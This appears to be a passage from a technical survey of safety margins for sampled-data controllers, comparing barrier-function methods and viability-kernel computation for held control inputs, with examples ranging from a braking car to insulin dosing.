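The unicycle travels at up to 5 units per second, so it can move 0.5 units in one control period of 0.1 seconds. The second and third methods keep it about that far from the obstacle. If the controller updated ten times as often, their strips would be a tenth as wide, but the strip of the second-derivative method would be a hundredth as wide.

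Breeden and colleagues simulated both systems with a period of 0.1 seconds. They also tried the last three methods in local versions, which recalculate the margin for the states reachable from the current one. With the exponential method and both versions of the top-speed method, the unicycle turned away from its target. The spacecraft failed with the global versions of the first three methods, but succeeded with the local versions and with the second-derivative method. When the unicycle had to pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide, it succeeded only with the second-derivative method.

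With the parameter setting used in the simulations, the second-derivative method gives exactly the braking formula for a car at full acceleration. But it handles braking less well, because it uses the same margin for every command. If each command is held for 0.1 seconds and the car is within 1.3 centimetres of its last chance to brake, no command satisfies the method's condition, although braking is safe. For a hold of one second, this distance is 1.3 metres. The hand proof avoids the problem by always allowing the car to brake.

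With the top-speed method, the strip would be at least 8.7 metres wide for a hold of 0.1 seconds and speeds up to 22 m/s. That method multiplies the car's speed through the state space by the steepest slope of B, as if the car were always heading straight for the boundary. A braking car moves quickly through the state space but parallel to the boundary, because its reserve stays constant.

Knowing less about the plant makes the margin larger. Niu and colleagues treat plants with unknown dynamics, and they subtract a term that does not shrink with the period. They get this term by bounding the change in the slope of B by twice the slope's largest possible value, however little the state has moved. Even with very fast control, their condition can hold at the boundary only if the state stops moving. They tested their controller on a simulated DC motor.

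### When the safe set itself shrinks

Holding each command for a full period affects when the car's controller may accelerate, but not which states are safe, because from any state with v² ≤ 2bd the car can brake immediately and keep braking. Other systems may need to change command several times within one period to stay safe, which a held controller can't do.

In *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems*, Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin (2014) study this using the viability kernel, the set of starting states from which at least one control signal keeps the system within its limits. Continuous-time methods usually allow any measurable signal, including those that switch arbitrarily often. Kaynama and colleagues point out that these methods therefore don't guarantee safety for held inputs, because the signal that keeps the system safe may not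 be constant over each sampling period.

Suppose dx/dt = u, where u can only be +1 or −1, and x must stay within 0.1 of zero. If u can switch at any time, every starting state in this range is safe. If the controller must hold each value for more than 0.2 seconds, no starting state is safe, because x moves more than 0.2, the width of the range, before u can change.

A safety proof that over-approximates the reachable set remains valid if it allows too many control signals, because every run has to be safe and extra runs only make the proof harder. A viability kernel requires only one safe run from each state, so extra signals can make unsafe states look safe. Held signals are measurable, though, so a state that a held controller can keep safe is also safe when any measurable signal is allowed.

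Kaynama and colleagues therefore compute the kernel for held inputs directly, for linear plants with convex limits. They first shrink the allowed region by M·e on every side, where M is the highest speed of the state and e is the sampling interval. If the state is inside the smaller region at every sample, it can't leave the original region in between. Half that margin would be enough, because the state is never more than M·e/2 from its position at the nearer sample. The algorithm then starts from a known safe state and searches outwards in random directions for the farthest states that a held control can keep safe. The region spanned by these states lies inside the true kernel. Kaynama and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft model with twelve state variables.

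A faster computer can't always shorten the interval. Kaynama and colleagues cite clinical trials for type 1 diabetes in which the controller could give insulin only every 30 minutes.
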